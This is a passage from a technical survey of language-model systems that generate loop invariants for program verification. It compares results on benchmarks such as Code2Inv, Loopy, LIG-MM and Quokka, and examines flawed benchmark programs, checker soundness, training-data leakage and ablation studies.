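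The checkers also differ. Z3 checks formulas about unbounded integers, while ESBMC checks C code, in which a 32-bit integer can overflow. A candidate may pass one check and fail or time out in the other. Given all these differences, a gap of ten or twenty problems between two papers' results is weak evidence that one method is better. It is safer to compare scores from a single run that used the same tasks and limits for every system.

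### The nine programs without an invariant

CLN2INV and G-CLN solved all 124 problems that remained after their developers removed nine of the 133. Ryan and colleagues called the nine invalid because some inputs satisfy the precondition but leave the goal false when the loop ends.

The loop with lo, hi and mid would have this fault if its precondition lacked mid > 0. If mid starts at −1, the program sets lo = 0 and hi = −2, skips the loop and fails the assertion. For such a program, an invariant that met all three conditions would prove a false assertion, so a solver that checks all three must reject every candidate.

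Later papers report 133 of 133. For the 2024 result, this was possible because Wu and colleagues repaired the programs. They accepted the nine cases already identified as unsolvable, found six more in their own review, and corrected all 15 using the original formula files as a guide.

The six extra cases must be among the 124 that CLN2INV and G-CLN had supposedly solved, but a sound check could not have accepted invariants for them if none existed. The most likely explanation is that the C programs and their formulas did not match. A program may be faulty as C code while its formula file defines a solvable problem, and a system judged on the formulas would then pass. Wu and colleagues used the formulas to correct the programs, which fits this explanation, but they do not list the individual faults.

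In reporting the 2025 result with o1, Bharti and colleagues mention neither the nine programs nor any repair. They may have used corrected copies or formulas that differ from the C text, or their check may have been too lenient.

The last possibility deserves a closer look because a listing in their paper asserts the negations of the three conditions and then calls Z3 once. Z3 looks for values that satisfy all the assertions, so this code would reject a candidate only if the same values broke all three conditions. The formula "true" would pass for every program, because nothing can break its entry condition. The correct test checks the three negations one at a time or joins them with "or".

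The paper's text describes three separate checks, and in a worked example Z3 rejects a candidate that fails only at exit, which the printed code could not reject. But the accepted answer in that example is also questionable, because it includes i ≥ 1 and i ≤ size + 1, which together imply size ≥ 0. The answer can hold at entry only if the precondition excludes negative sizes, and the paper does not print the precondition.

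If the check was sound, the dispute affects at most 15 programs, and removing them all would still leave 118 solved at the first attempt. An unsound check would put the whole figure in doubt. Publishing the 133 invariants and the exact formulas would let anyone find out in minutes whether the check was sound.

A benchmark can include faulty programs if it labels them. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) uses a larger collection that includes Code2Inv and sorts 555 programs with one loop and one method into 469 whose assertions an invariant can prove and 86 with an assertion that can fail.

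### The cost of wrong guesses

A count of solved problems leaves out how many candidates the solver rejected. Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023) measured this number in *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, using a larger collection of 940 problems, 541 of which fit in the models' prompts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received no worked examples and generated candidates for each problem until one passed or ten minutes had elapsed.

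GPT-3.5 solved 250 problems and GPT-4 solved 188. OpenAI's usage limits allowed about a tenth as many samples from GPT-4, so its lower count doesn't show that it is weaker. On the problems each model solved, the first correct invariant appeared at position 190 on average for GPT-3.5 (median 62) and 39 for GPT-4 (median 9).

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a ranker, iRank, to reduce the number of solver calls. An existing language model turns the problem and each candidate invariant into lists of numbers. iRank learns to transform these lists so that correct invariants lie close to their problem and incorrect ones lie far away. The solver then tries the closest candidates first.

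| Order in which the solver tries candidates | GPT-3.5: median position of the first correct one | GPT-3.5: correct at the first try | GPT-4: median position | GPT-4: correct at the first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 62 | 5.2% | 9 | 17.6% |
| Random | 31 | 8.0% | 5 | 31.9% |
| iRank (best version) | 4 | 29.2% | 2 | 44.7% |

Random order beats the models' own order by a factor of about two because generation stopped at the first success. The correct answer was therefore usually last in the list, and shuffling moves it to the middle on average. Random order is thus the fair baseline for iRank. Over that baseline, iRank's gain is large for GPT-3.5, from 31 to 4, and modest for GPT-4, from 5 to 2. The same lists of numbers without the extra training did no better than random order.

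Whether ranking saves time depends on which step is slowest. Chakraborty and colleagues count only calls to Z3, not calls to the language model. That makes sense for an interactive verifier such as Dafny, where a person may spend time on each failed attempt. For a short loop with linear arithmetic, Z3 usually finishes quickly and the model is the slow part. If o1 really needs only one proposal per problem on Code2Inv, there are no alternatives to rank.

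### Generating and repairing

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) studied what helps a model guess invariants well and whether it can fix a wrong guess. The study started from the same 940 problems, kept the 429 for which someone had already found an invariant, and drew a random sample of 210. This excludes unsolvable problems, but also solvable ones that no earlier attempt had solved.

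Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, mostly described the problem in prose and produced nothing usable. GPT-4o solved 40% of the problems with at least one of 50 answers. A list of instructions on how to build an invariant raised this to 49%, and two solved examples of similar problems raised it to 76%. Examples of wrong invariants lowered it to 34%.

Instructions and examples together gave 78%, the study's highest figure. But Akhond and colleagues excluded the 53% of those prompts that exceeded the model's length limit, so the 76% figure is safer to rely on.

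Even that figure partly reflects how the examples were chosen. Akhond and colleagues searched the same collection for problems with a similar structure, and the collection contains near-duplicates. In one pair they print, the precondition and the loop are identical. The example's goal is that x = 0 once y reaches 1024, while the new problem's goal is only that x is not 1. Any invariant that solves the example also solves the new problem, so the model can copy it word for word. It is unknown how many of the 210 problems had such a near-duplicate.

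In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote separate formulas for entry, preservation and exit, and then tried to combine them into one. It met the entry condition for 45% of the problems, exit for 40% and preservation for only 15%. For 26 problems it had a formula for each condition, but it combined them successfully for just 15 of them. The separate scores are a poor guide to difficulty because trivial answers would have scored 100%. The formula "true" always passes entry and preservation, and "false" always passes preservation and exit. The hard part of finding an invariant is meeting all three conditions with one formula, which the split postpones until the last step.

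For the repair test, the study took the first two wrong invariants for each problem, 420 in all, and returned them to the model with the solver's feedback. GPT-4o repaired 6% when the feedback identified only the condition that had failed, and 16% when it also included the values that violated the condition. Mistral-large, the other model tested, repaired 4% and 7%. Some of these repairs only removed a stray word, such as "code", that had made the formula unreadable.

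These rates are much lower than o3-mini's. Bharti and colleagues report that o3-mini repaired all 38 of its failed first answers within three further rounds. The model was not the only difference between the two tests. Akhond and colleagues used a harder mix of problems and asked for a repair of each wrong answer, while o3-mini could use several rounds, with access to all its previous attempts. Counterexamples helped in both studies, but GPT-4o's low rate suggests that a model must already be fairly good at the task to make much use of them.

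## The 97.8% score: a model and a model checker on 316 short loops

LaM4Inv, a system that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, solved 309 of 316 loop-invariant problems. This is the 97.8% score that Deng and colleagues single out. LaM4Inv combines a language model with Z3 and a bounded model checker, which looks for violations within a limited number of loop passes. The best of eight older systems solved 219 of the same problems.

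### The 316 problems

Wu and colleagues started from the 133 Code2Inv programs, in their corrected form, and added 183 more. They translated 84 by hand from formula files of the 2019 SyGuS contest and took 99 from the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, a yearly competition between software verifiers. They excluded SV-COMP programs that had pointers, arrays, nested or multiple loops, or more than 100 lines. LaM4Inv solved all 133 Code2Inv problems, 81 of the 84 from SyGuS and 95 of the 99 from SV-COMP.

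LIPuS, a refinement of the Code2Inv system, solved 124 of the 133 old problems but only 35 of the 183 new ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The new problems are still easy by practical standards, and Wu and colleagues call the whole set basic and liken it to toy problems. They also left out nonlinear arithmetic, because SMT solvers often cannot check the invariants it needs.

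### From four wrong answers to an invariant

The idea behind LaM4Inv is that a model often writes down every part of the right invariant, but seldom in the same answer. Of the GPT model's four wrong answers for the loop with lo, hi and mid, one contains "hi − lo = 2·mid" and two others contain "mid ≥ 0". Joined with "and", these two parts are the invariant. The system has to find out which parts to keep, and it proceeds as follows:

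1. The model receives the C program and a request for invariants, with the advice to consider both a run that never enters the loop and the moment when the loop ends.
2. Z3 checks the answer for entry, preservation and exit. If all three hold, the problem is solved.
3. Otherwise LaM4Inv splits the answer at each "and", and the bounded model checker ESBMC tests every part separately. Parts that survive go into a store.
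4. LaM4Inv joins everything in the store with "and" and sends the result to Z3.
5. After a failed check, the next prompt contains the failed candidate, the condition it broke and Z3's counterexample. The cycle then repeats.

The system gives up after 50 proposals, including recombined ones, or after 600 seconds. It averaged 3.7 proposals and 35.7 seconds on the problems it solved.

Bounded model checking, used in step 3, writes out the loop body a fixed number of times, which turns the loop into straight-line code. A solver then searches for an allowed input that breaks a given assertion along the way. Let s₀ be the state before the loop and sᵢ the state after i passes, and let T(s, s′) mean that the guard holds in s and one pass leads to s′. To test a part p with bound k, the solver looks for values that satisfy

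P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ∧ ¬p(sᵢ)

for some i from 0 to k. LaM4Inv uses a bound of 10. Unlike a test run, this search covers every allowed starting value at once, but it learns nothing about the eleventh pass.

In the example, the filter keeps "hi − lo = 2·mid" and "mid ≥ 0" and discards the other three equations. Z3 accepts the combination of the two it keeps.

Z3 could not have done the filtering alone, because it also checks states that no run reaches. It rejects "hi − lo = 2·mid" because of states with a negative mid, and the system would then discard a part it needs. The bounded model checker starts from the precondition, so it checks only states that occur in real runs.

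However, the check can miss a part that becomes false late. For example, "lo ≤ 10" would survive ten passes of this loop, although a run that starts with mid = 11 breaks it. Z3 would still reject any candidate containing it, so the final answer stays sound. But Wu and colleagues' algorithm never removes a part from the store, so one false part spoils every later recombination. After that, only a complete answer from the model can solve the problem.

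### Two loops that gave LaM4Inv trouble

Wu and colleagues show one loop that LaM4Inv solved slowly for this reason. Its counter x runs from 0 to 1,000,000, while y rises by 1 per pass for the first half and falls by 1 per pass for the second. The goal is to prove that y = 0 at the end. The model proposed that y equals x in the first half and x − 500,000 in the second. The second claim is wrong because y equals 1,000,000 − x there, but no run exposes the error before pass 500,000. With a bound of 10, the filter could not catch this error, so the system had to wait for the model to produce the whole invariant.

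It never solved the other loop:

```
assume x = 0
while x < 99:
    if y is even: x = x + 2
    else:         x = x + 1
assert x and y are both even or both odd
```

The value of y never changes. If y is even, x stays even and stops at 100. If y is odd, x stops at 99. An invariant therefore needs two cases: either y is odd and x ≤ 99, or x and y are both even and x ≤ 100. The model proposed nearly the same formula, but its first case also required x to be odd, which is false at the start. Deleting that condition would have repaired the answer. But when an answer is made of alternatives, the filter tests the whole formula and discards it if it fails. It does not look for faulty conditions inside an alternative, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

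The C program has another problem, which Wu and colleagues do not discuss. It compares x % 2 with y % 2, and in C, −1 % 2 is −1. If y is −1, the loop stops at x = 99, where the remainders are 1 and −1, so the assertion fails. Z3's remainder is never negative, so the goal is provable if the formula file uses it. In that case, the filter could reject even the correct invariant, because ESBMC reads the C code and Z3 reads the formulas.

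### What the solver and the filter contribute

Wu and colleagues also ran LaM4Inv with parts switched off, using four models:

| Model | Full system | Without the bounded model checker | Without solver feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 309 | 275 | 246 |
| GPT-4 | 306 | 275 | 241 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 271 | 248 | 265 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 233 | 214 | 231 |

With feedback, GPT-4-Turbo solved 63 more problems and the small Llama model only 2 more, which fits the earlier finding that a model must already be fairly good to use a counterexample. But the simpler prompt in the last column drops the advice about entering and leaving the loop as well as the feedback, and it stays the same from one query to the next. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4-Turbo probably gave much the same answer each time, so the filter got few new parts. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo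 did better here because its answers to a repeated prompt varied more.

None of these scores measures a model answering once without help. The score of 275 still allows up to 50 proposals with counterexamples in between, and the score of 246 includes filtering and recombining.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, a later study by Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), comes closest to measuring how often a model's single unaided answer is correct. It used 460 programs, 313 of them from the set of 316, and ran each one five times. GPT-4.1's first answer was correct in 1,259 of the 2,300 runs, or 55%. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the share was only 30%. That is surprisingly low compared with the 95 of 133 that Bharti and colleagues report for o3-mini's first answers, though the problems and the checkers differ.

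Allowing more attempts per problem also raises scores on its own. On the 210 problems of Akhond and colleagues, GPT-4o, given no instructions or examples, solved 19% within ten attempts and 40% within fifty.

### Clause2Inv: 312, and how much of it needs a language model

*Clause2Inv* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a successor to LaM4Inv from largely the same team, took 29.1 seconds to solve the loop that LaM4Inv had failed on. Its prompt asks the model for simple comparisons rather than whole invariants, and forbids "and" and "or". A separate search procedure then combines the comparisons.

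One loop starts with x = 0 and adds 1 to x while x < n, and the goal is to prove that x = n at exit if n is not negative. The obvious candidate, "x ≤ n", fails at entry because n may be negative. A candidate that fails at entry is too strict, so the procedure adds an alternative with "or". One that fails at exit is too weak, so the procedure adds a condition with "and". If preservation fails, it tries both. It tests each new combination against all stored counterexamples and sends the shortest one that passes to Z3. For this loop, the model also supplied "x = 0" after a prompt that directed it to the precondition, and "x ≤ n or x = 0" passed after 10.8 seconds in total. The older Code2Inv system had generated both parts by its 13th guess but needed 225 guesses to combine them.

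With GPT-4o mini, Clause2Inv solved 312 of the 316 problems. That is three more than LaM4Inv, whose score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the difference means little. The comparisons without the full system are more informative:

- GPT-4o mini, asked for complete invariants with no combining step, solved 225.
- The combining procedure, fed with randomly generated comparisons and no language model at all, solved 227.
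- The same procedure, fed with the guesses of CLN2INV and G-CLN together, solved 287.

Search methods without a language model reach 91% on this suite. Using the language model solves 25 more problems than the best combination of such methods, and 85 more than random guessing. A score near 98% is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do by itself.

Clause2Inv gains more on nonlinear problems, where a template has far more formulas to cover. It solved 44 of 50, against 28 for the best competitor. One of the 44 is Bresenham's algorithm for drawing a line on a grid of pixels. The key equation, v = 2Y − X + 2Y·x − 2X·y, links the algorithm's error term v to the current position (x, y). Cao and colleagues consider this equation hard to find even for someone who knows the algorithm. The proof also has to bound x when the loop ends, which Clause2Inv's invariant does indirectly by including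 the goal with its equals sign weakened to "at least".

### Reruns and harder problems in 2026

LORIS, the system of Li and colleagues, improves the feedback instead of the search. When a candidate fails, the model must write a proof of the failed condition in ordinary language. A second session translates each step of the proof into a logical implication, and Z3 checks whether any of the implications is false.

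In one example, a counter j starts at 1 and the loop runs while j ≤ m. GPT-4o left out the bound j ≤ m + 1, then inferred j = m + 1 from j > m in its proof. That inference was marked invalid in the next prompt, and the model added the missing bound. In a manual check of the translations, 90 of 108 steps were faithful. A bad translation wastes time but cannot cause a false invariant to be accepted, because Frama-C does the final check.

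This kind of feedback works less well when the model has misread the whole loop. In one failed case, a branch that flips the sign of y can never run because its conditions contradict each other. GPT-4.1 treated the branch as reachable and kept repairing its claims about negative values of y.

*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds the invariant one condition at a time, and each new condition may rely on those already proved. In the loop with lo, hi and mid, "hi ≥ lo" fails the preservation check on its own. Once LimICE has proved hi − lo = 2·mid, the guard mid > 0 implies that hi exceeds lo by at least 2, and "hi ≥ lo" passes. If the language model stops producing useful suggestions, LimICE switches to an older method that learns decision trees from the stored counterexamples.

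Both teams reran the earlier systems. Fan and colleagues first corrected errors in the suite and removed redundant problems, leaving 313 that they describe as slightly harder. They then added 54 problems, rewritten by hand from a collection used in another solver competition.

| System | Original result on 316 problems | Li and colleagues: 460 programs, solved in at least one of five runs | Same programs, average success per run | Fan and colleagues: 313 corrected problems | Fan and colleagues: 54 new problems |
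|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 309 (97.8%) | 414 (90%) | 84.6% | 274 (88%) | 18 (33%) |
| Clause2Inv | 312 (98.7%) | 409 (89%) | 84.9% | 289 (92%) | 22 (41%) |
| LORIS | – | 445 (97%) | 93.1% | – | – |
| LimICE | – | – | – | 312 (99.7%) | 37 (69%) |

The reruns used GPT-4.1 in one study and DeepSeek V3.2 in the other, both newer than the model that produced the 97.8% score. LaM4Inv still scored about ten points lower on nearly the same problems. The corrections explain some of the drop. LaM4Inv's prompts may also suit the GPT-4 models of 2024 better than DeepSeek, and a team has less reason to tune a rival's system than its own.

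On the 50 nonlinear problems, LimICE solved 47, Clause2Inv 38 and LaM4Inv 31. LORIS also solved 47 with its best models, but it used different models and counted a problem as solved if any of five runs succeeded.

*BALI*, by Wang, Wang and Cheng (2026), concerns programs with many branches. It separates the paths through a program, has the model describe each path, checks those descriptions with a solver and then combines them. In preliminary tests on SV-COMP programs, some with nested loops, it succeeded where LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv often failed. Wang and colleagues give no scores and have not yet automated the whole procedure. The two older systems were at a disadvantage because their benchmark contains only single loops.

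### Leakage into training data

A model that was trained on these problems and their solutions could answer from memory. Wu and colleagues concede that the problems may have been in the training data, but say the invariants probably were not, because the benchmark files contain only the programs and the conditions to prove. Cao and colleagues make the same point and add that they prepared the new C programs by hand.

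This reply has weakened since 2024. Papers now print invariants for several of the problems, including the loop with lo, hi and mid, and Cao and colleagues have put their experimental results online. The training data of later models may include this material. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a study of induction proofs for hardware, raises the same concern that answers to its own loop problems might be on the internet.

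*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) takes two precautions against its model recalling answers from training data. It translates the Code2Inv programs from C into Java, and it draws a large share of its other programs from work that appeared after the model's training cutoff. The second precaution is the better safeguard, because translation protects only against word-for-word recall, and an invariant such as "hi − lo = 2·mid" is the right answer in either language.

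The scores give some indirect evidence against wholesale recall of the best-known problems. The 133 Code2Inv problems have been public in this form since 2018, so memory should help most with those. Yet GPT-4o mini alone solved 69% of them and 73% of the 183 later additions, and Fan and colleagues' results for DeepSeek V3.2 alone come to 53% and 65%. Cao and colleagues explain that the older problems need more complicated combinations of simple conditions. The evidence is limited because the later problems also come from public collections.

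DeepSeek alone solved only 8 of Fan and colleagues' 54 new problems. The new problems are harder, since the best system without a language model also fell, from 80% on the older set to 22% on the new one. DeepSeek's drop therefore need not be a sign of leakage in the older set.

### Measuring with a nearly solved suite

When a model runs inside a larger system, the final score does little to show which model is better. LORIS solved 445 programs with GPT-4.1 and 431 with GPT-4o mini, a difference of 3%. The difference in first answers was much larger, with GPT-4.1 correct in 1,259 runs and GPT-4o mini in 722. LimICE solved 326 of its 367 linear problems with a model of only 7 billion parameters, 39 of them through the decision-tree fallback. Comparisons of models on these loops should therefore report first answers.

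Repeated runs measure reliability, which a count of solved problems does not show. With GPT-4o mini, LORIS solved more programs at least once (431 against 408 for Clause2Inv), but Clause2Inv succeeded in slightly more of the individual runs (82.6% against 81.9%). The ranking therefore depends on whether a user can run each tool several times.

To compare two ways of combining conditions, Fan and colleagues recorded five sets of ten rounds of DeepSeek's suggestions and ran both methods on the same recordings. LimICE's step-by-step method solved an average of 309 of the 367 problems, and Clause2Inv's method solved 298. Fan and colleagues then dropped every problem that both methods had always solved within five rounds, which left 105 problems, 59 of them from the older 313. On these 105, the scores were 47 and 36, so the gap was still 11 problems but grew from 3 percentage points to 10. Fan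 and colleagues selected this subset based on the two methods' failures, so it is better suited to comparing those methods than to ranking other systems.

Even a perfect system might not reach 100%. Li and colleagues inspected LORIS's failures by hand and traced a few to Frama-C's handling of certain C features, and others to programs that cannot be verified.

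## Longer programs, arrays and memory, and whether an invariant helps

Wu and colleagues excluded arrays, pointers and nested loops from their 316 problems, and most of the problems are easy for software without a language model. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran Ultimate Automizer on them. Automizer is a verifier for C programs that searches for its own invariants and regularly wins medals at SV-COMP. Within ten seconds, it had solved 299 problems and LaM4Inv had solved 144. After ten minutes, each had solved 299.

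So a model can score well on such loops and add almost nothing to an existing tool. Other suites are more demanding. Loopy includes arrays and recursion, and LIG-MM has programs that rearrange linked lists and trees in memory. Quokka uses programs that average 52 lines, compared with 18 for the 316 problems, and records whether the model's invariant helps Automizer reach an answer it would otherwise have missed.

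### How Loopy's programs were chosen, and the scores

Kamath and colleagues built the tool Loopy around GPT-4, and their test programs now share its name. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, the 2023 version of the work, started from 1,166 C programs taken from the collections behind several older tools, including Code2Inv, and from SV-COMP's directories of loop problems. Removing programs that had arrays or pointers, were ambiguous in meaning or ran over 500 lines left 1,005. Loopy uses the 469 of these that have one loop, one method and assertions that an invariant can prove. The single-loop requirement excluded 240 programs with more than one loop.

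The 2024 version added 169 programs with arrays or pointers, which have 4.4 loops on average and up to 13. It also added 31 programs that use recursion instead of loops. Frama-C, the checker, cannot handle dynamic memory allocation, so Kamath and colleagues removed it by hand where it did not matter.

| Programs | Total | GPT-4 with a basic prompt | Loopy with GPT-4 | Ultimate Automizer | Loopy or Automizer |
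|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop, numbers only | 469 | 237 (51%) | 398 (85%) | 430 (92%) | 461 (98%) |
| Arrays or pointers | 169 | 60 (36%) | 127 (75%) | 12 (7%) | 128 (76%) |
| Recursion | 31 | 14 (45%) | 16 (52%) | 20 (65%) | 23 (74%) |

The 51% is a pass@15 score. A longer prompt, with an explanation of loop invariants and advice to bound every variable, raised the count from 237 to 293. A filtering algorithm called Houdini raised it to 383. Loopy reached 398 by using seven of the fifteen queries to repair rejected answers based on Frama-C's error messages.

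The 36% for arrays is not comparable with the 51%. The paper's summary lists the 36% (60 programs) under plain GPT-4, but its detailed account lists the same 60 programs as the result of eight answers with Houdini. If the detailed account is right, the whole rise from 60 to 127 programs came from better instructions.

### Houdini

GPT-4 often wrote the right conditions mixed with wrong ones, or spread them over several answers, as Wu and colleagues also found with their loops. Houdini, an algorithm that Flanagan and Leino devised in 2001 for the Java checker ESC/Java, separates the right conditions from the wrong ones.

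Houdini pools the conditions from every answer and runs the checker on the whole pool. It deletes the conditions that are false at entry and those that a pass through the loop can break even when everything in the pool held before the pass. It repeats this until no condition fails. The surviving conditions then jointly pass entry and preservation, and the checker only has to test whether they prove the goal.

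The four wrong answers that a GPT model gave for the loop with lo, hi and mid contain five different conditions:

- lo + mid = hi
- lo + hi = 2·mid
- hi = 2·mid
- hi − lo = 2·mid
- mid ≥ 0

In the first round, lo + mid = hi fails at entry. The other two false equations survive this round because the five conditions together force mid to be 0, so the loop makes no further pass that could break them. In the second round, the remaining four conditions imply lo = 0 and hi = 2·mid. A pass raises lo to 1 and lowers hi by 1 and 2·mid by 2, so lo + hi = 2·mid and hi = 2·mid both fail. In the third round, hi − lo = 2·mid and mid ≥ 0 both survive, and they prove the goal.

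Houdini used three checks on five conditions, which have 32 subsets. Every round except the last deletes at least one condition, so n conditions take at most n checks. Fifty conditions would take at most 50 checks, while trying every subset would take about 10¹⁵.

The shortcut is safe because Houdini never deletes a condition required for the proof. Suppose some subset of the pool passes the entry and preservation checks. If all its members hold before a loop iteration, they all hold after it. Houdini's preservation check assumes that the whole remaining pool holds before the iteration, including this subset, so no member of the subset fails. The subset therefore survives every round, and Houdini ends with the largest such subset. Adding conditions with "and" only makes an invariant stronger, so if the largest subset does not prove the goal, no smaller one will. This assumes that the checker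 can prove every true condition. If its solver times out on a good condition, Houdini deletes that condition too.

Houdini would delete "lo ≤ 10" because a pass that starts at lo = 10 breaks it, while LaM4Inv's filter would keep it. But Houdini can only delete, so it cannot weaken "x ≤ n" to "x ≤ n or x = 0" the way Clause2Inv's search does. Loopy leaves weakening to its repair step. In one program, y has an arbitrary value until the first pass sets it, so the proposed "y < 10" failed at entry. GPT-4 repaired it to "x = 1 or y < 10", where x = 1 is true only before the first pass.

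Most of Loopy's remaining failures are of this kind. Of the 71 programs it did not solve, 44 needed an invariant containing an "or", often because the loop changes its behaviour partway. In one of them, x and y rise together until x reaches 50, and then y falls. This is nearly the same as the loop that LaM4Inv had trouble with because of its million passes. For another 10 programs, Loopy found a sufficient invariant but Frama-C could not finish the proof.

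Houdini also narrows the gap between models, since a weaker model only has to produce the right pieces somewhere in fifteen answers. With Houdini, GPT-3.5 solved 370 of the 469 programs and GPT-4 solved 383.

### What GPT-4 adds to Automizer

On the 469 numerical loops, Automizer beats Loopy and is faster, at 23 seconds per program against 186 on a random sample of 50. But they fail on different programs. Loopy solved 31 of the 39 that Automizer missed. One of these is another loop with two phases, where y climbs with x up to N + 1 and then descends, and the goal is to show that x stays below 2N + 3. Loopy found the invariant:

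(x ≤ N + 1 ⇒ y = x) ∧ (x > N + 1 ⇒ y = 2(N + 1) − x)

The loop ends when y drops below zero. The second half of the invariant implies that x is then 2N + 2, just under the limit. GPT-4 can evidently handle some loops of the type that causes most of its failures.

Arrays reverse the ranking. Automizer solved 12 of the 169 programs, and only one of those was beyond Loopy. Array invariants usually have to speak about every element at once, as in this program:

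```
for i from 0 to N-1: a[i] = 3
for i from 0 to N-1:
    if i+1 divides N: a[i] = a[i] - 1
    else:             a[i] = a[i] - 2
assert every a[i] <= 2
```

For the second loop, the natural invariant is that all elements before position i are 1 or 2. This is true, but it fails the preservation check because the next pass subtracts from a[i], and the invariant doesn't specify the value of a[i] before the subtraction. The proof also needs the fact that the elements from i onwards still have the values they had when the loop began. GPT-4 left this out until the prompt included an instruction to describe the elements a loop has not reached yet. Advice of this kind raised the score from 102 to 127, although the 127 do not include all of the original 102.

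Conventional tools may be able to do better than 7% on arrays. Automizer is a general verifier, and Kamath and colleagues did not run Diffy, a tool designed to prove properties of array programs. Some of the array programs came from the work on Diffy.

For the recursive programs, the model must supply a precondition and a postcondition for each method. For example, if isOdd and isEven call each other, it can state that for n ≥ 0, isOdd returns the remainder of n divided by 2 and isEven returns 1 minus that remainder. Loopy solved three programs that Automizer did not, but it is hard to conclude much from a set of 31 programs. Kamath and colleagues also applied Loopy to loop termination, where Automizer again solved more.

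### LIG-MM: loops that rearrange memory

Loopy can handle memory only as far as Frama-C can. Real C code often builds lists and trees from cells joined by pointers, variables that hold memory addresses. *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LIG-MM, a suite of 312 such programs. Of these, 187 come from university homework and 83 from the Linux kernel, the C library GlibC and two operating systems for small devices, LiteOS and Zephyr. The rest come from SV-COMP and the test set of an older tool, SLING.

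The standard example reverses a linked list that starts at p:

```
w = null, v = p
while v is not null:
    t = v.tail
    v.tail = w
    w = v
    v = t
```

At every moment w points to the part already reversed and v to the part still to come. The invariant "w starts a proper list and v starts a proper list" is true in every run, but a pass can break it when started from other states that satisfy it. It allows w and v to point to the same cell, where the line v.tail = w would make the cell point to itself.

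In ordinary logic, we would have to add that every cell of one list differs from every cell of the other. Separation logic expresses this with the connective ∗, where P ∗ Q holds if the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. The predicate list(x), whose definition also uses ∗, holds if either x is null and the memory is empty, or x points to a cell with some tail z and list(z) holds of the rest of the memory.

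With this connective the invariant is short:

list(w) ∗ list(v)

When the loop starts, w is null and uses no memory, and v is the original list. Each pass moves the first cell of v's list to the front of w's, which keeps the two lists disjoint. When v is null, w's list contains all the cells. Liu and colleagues use a more detailed version, which also records that p, originally the first cell, is now the last cell of the reversed part.

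The suite tests memory safety, meaning that the program must never follow an invalid pointer and must end with a well-formed structure. This is weaker than correctness, because a program that returned the list in its original order would also end with list(w).

GPT-4 produced a correct invariant for 12.5% of the programs on the first attempt and for 18% within eight attempts. SLING, which infers invariants from program runs, reached 13% and 22%. AutoSpec, a language-model system designed for numerical properties, solved none of the programs. Liu and colleagues checked badly formatted answers by hand, so the scoring was, if anything, lenient towards GPT-4.

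Their own system, LLM-SE, reached 39% and 43% with a model of only 350 million parameters. It first executes the loop body several times on formulas instead of concrete values. For the list reversal, the first resulting formula has w pointing to p, the next has w pointing to a cell that points to p, the next has two cells in between, and so on. The model has to recognise the pattern and propose "a chain of cells from w to p". A solver checks whether the proposal can replace the corresponding parts of each formula, and the system continues until the proposals cover everything.

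Liu and colleagues trained the model on 200,000 exercises in which it had to fold up definitions, such as that of list(x), that they had unfolded. Without this training and the accompanying data augmentation, the first-attempt score fell to 8%, and it fell to zero when they also removed the formula execution.

GPT-4 received the definitions in its prompt but did not have this machinery around it, so the comparison favours LLM-SE as a system and is weaker evidence about the models themselves. The comparison dates from 2024 and includes no other large general model, so GPT-4's 18% does not indicate how 2026 models would perform. The scores by data structure may stay useful for longer because they show which structures are harder. GPT-4 solved 34% of the programs with singly linked lists within eight attempts but only 14% of those with doubly linked lists, where each cell also points backwards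 and the invariant has to keep both directions consistent.

### Quokka: two queries to a verifier

Quokka tests whether a proof needed the model's help, while Loopy and LIG-MM only count the proofs that the model helped to complete. Quokka appeared in 2025 as InvBench, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it for 2026 under the title *Quokka*. Its 866 problems are SV-COMP programs with loops, and many have several loops, several functions, arrays or pointers.

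The model sees the program and the places where its loops begin. It chooses one place and writes one condition for it. Automizer then receives two queries, which run in parallel:

1. Is the condition true every time a run reaches that place?
2. Does the program's assertion hold if one assumes the condition there?

To pose the second query, Quokka inserts an "assume" statement, which discards any run in which the condition is false. Automizer can answer each query with "proved" or "refuted", or it can fail to decide. Quokka combines the answers as follows:

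| The condition | The assertion, with the condition assumed | Verdict on the original program |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | Refuted | The assertion can fail |
| Proved | Proved | The assertion always holds |
| Proved | Undecided | Undecided |
| Refuted or undecided | Proved or undecided | Undecided |

Both decisive verdicts are sound if Automizer is sound. Adding an assumption to a program can only remove runs. If a run breaks the assertion under the assumption, the same run exists in the original program, so the assertion can fail there too, whether or not the model's condition is true. For the positive verdict, the first query has shown that the condition holds in every run, so the assumption removed none, and Automizer's proof for the restricted program also applies to the original.

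Quokka accepts much more than the three-part check with Z3. It counts a statement as a correct invariant if Automizer can prove it true, even if the statement is too weak to help prove anything else. For the loop with lo, hi and mid, Z3 rejected "hi − lo = 2·mid", but Quokka accepts it if Automizer can prove it, and Automizer is allowed to infer "mid ≥ 0" along the way.

### Correct invariants and extra problems solved

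Wei and colleagues report how many correct invariants each model produced, and how many problems Quokka solved within a time limit that Automizer on its own did not. The times include the model's running time.

| Model | Correct invariants (of 866) | Extra problems at 60 seconds | Extra problems at 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with two solved examples | 764 | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |
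| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 |
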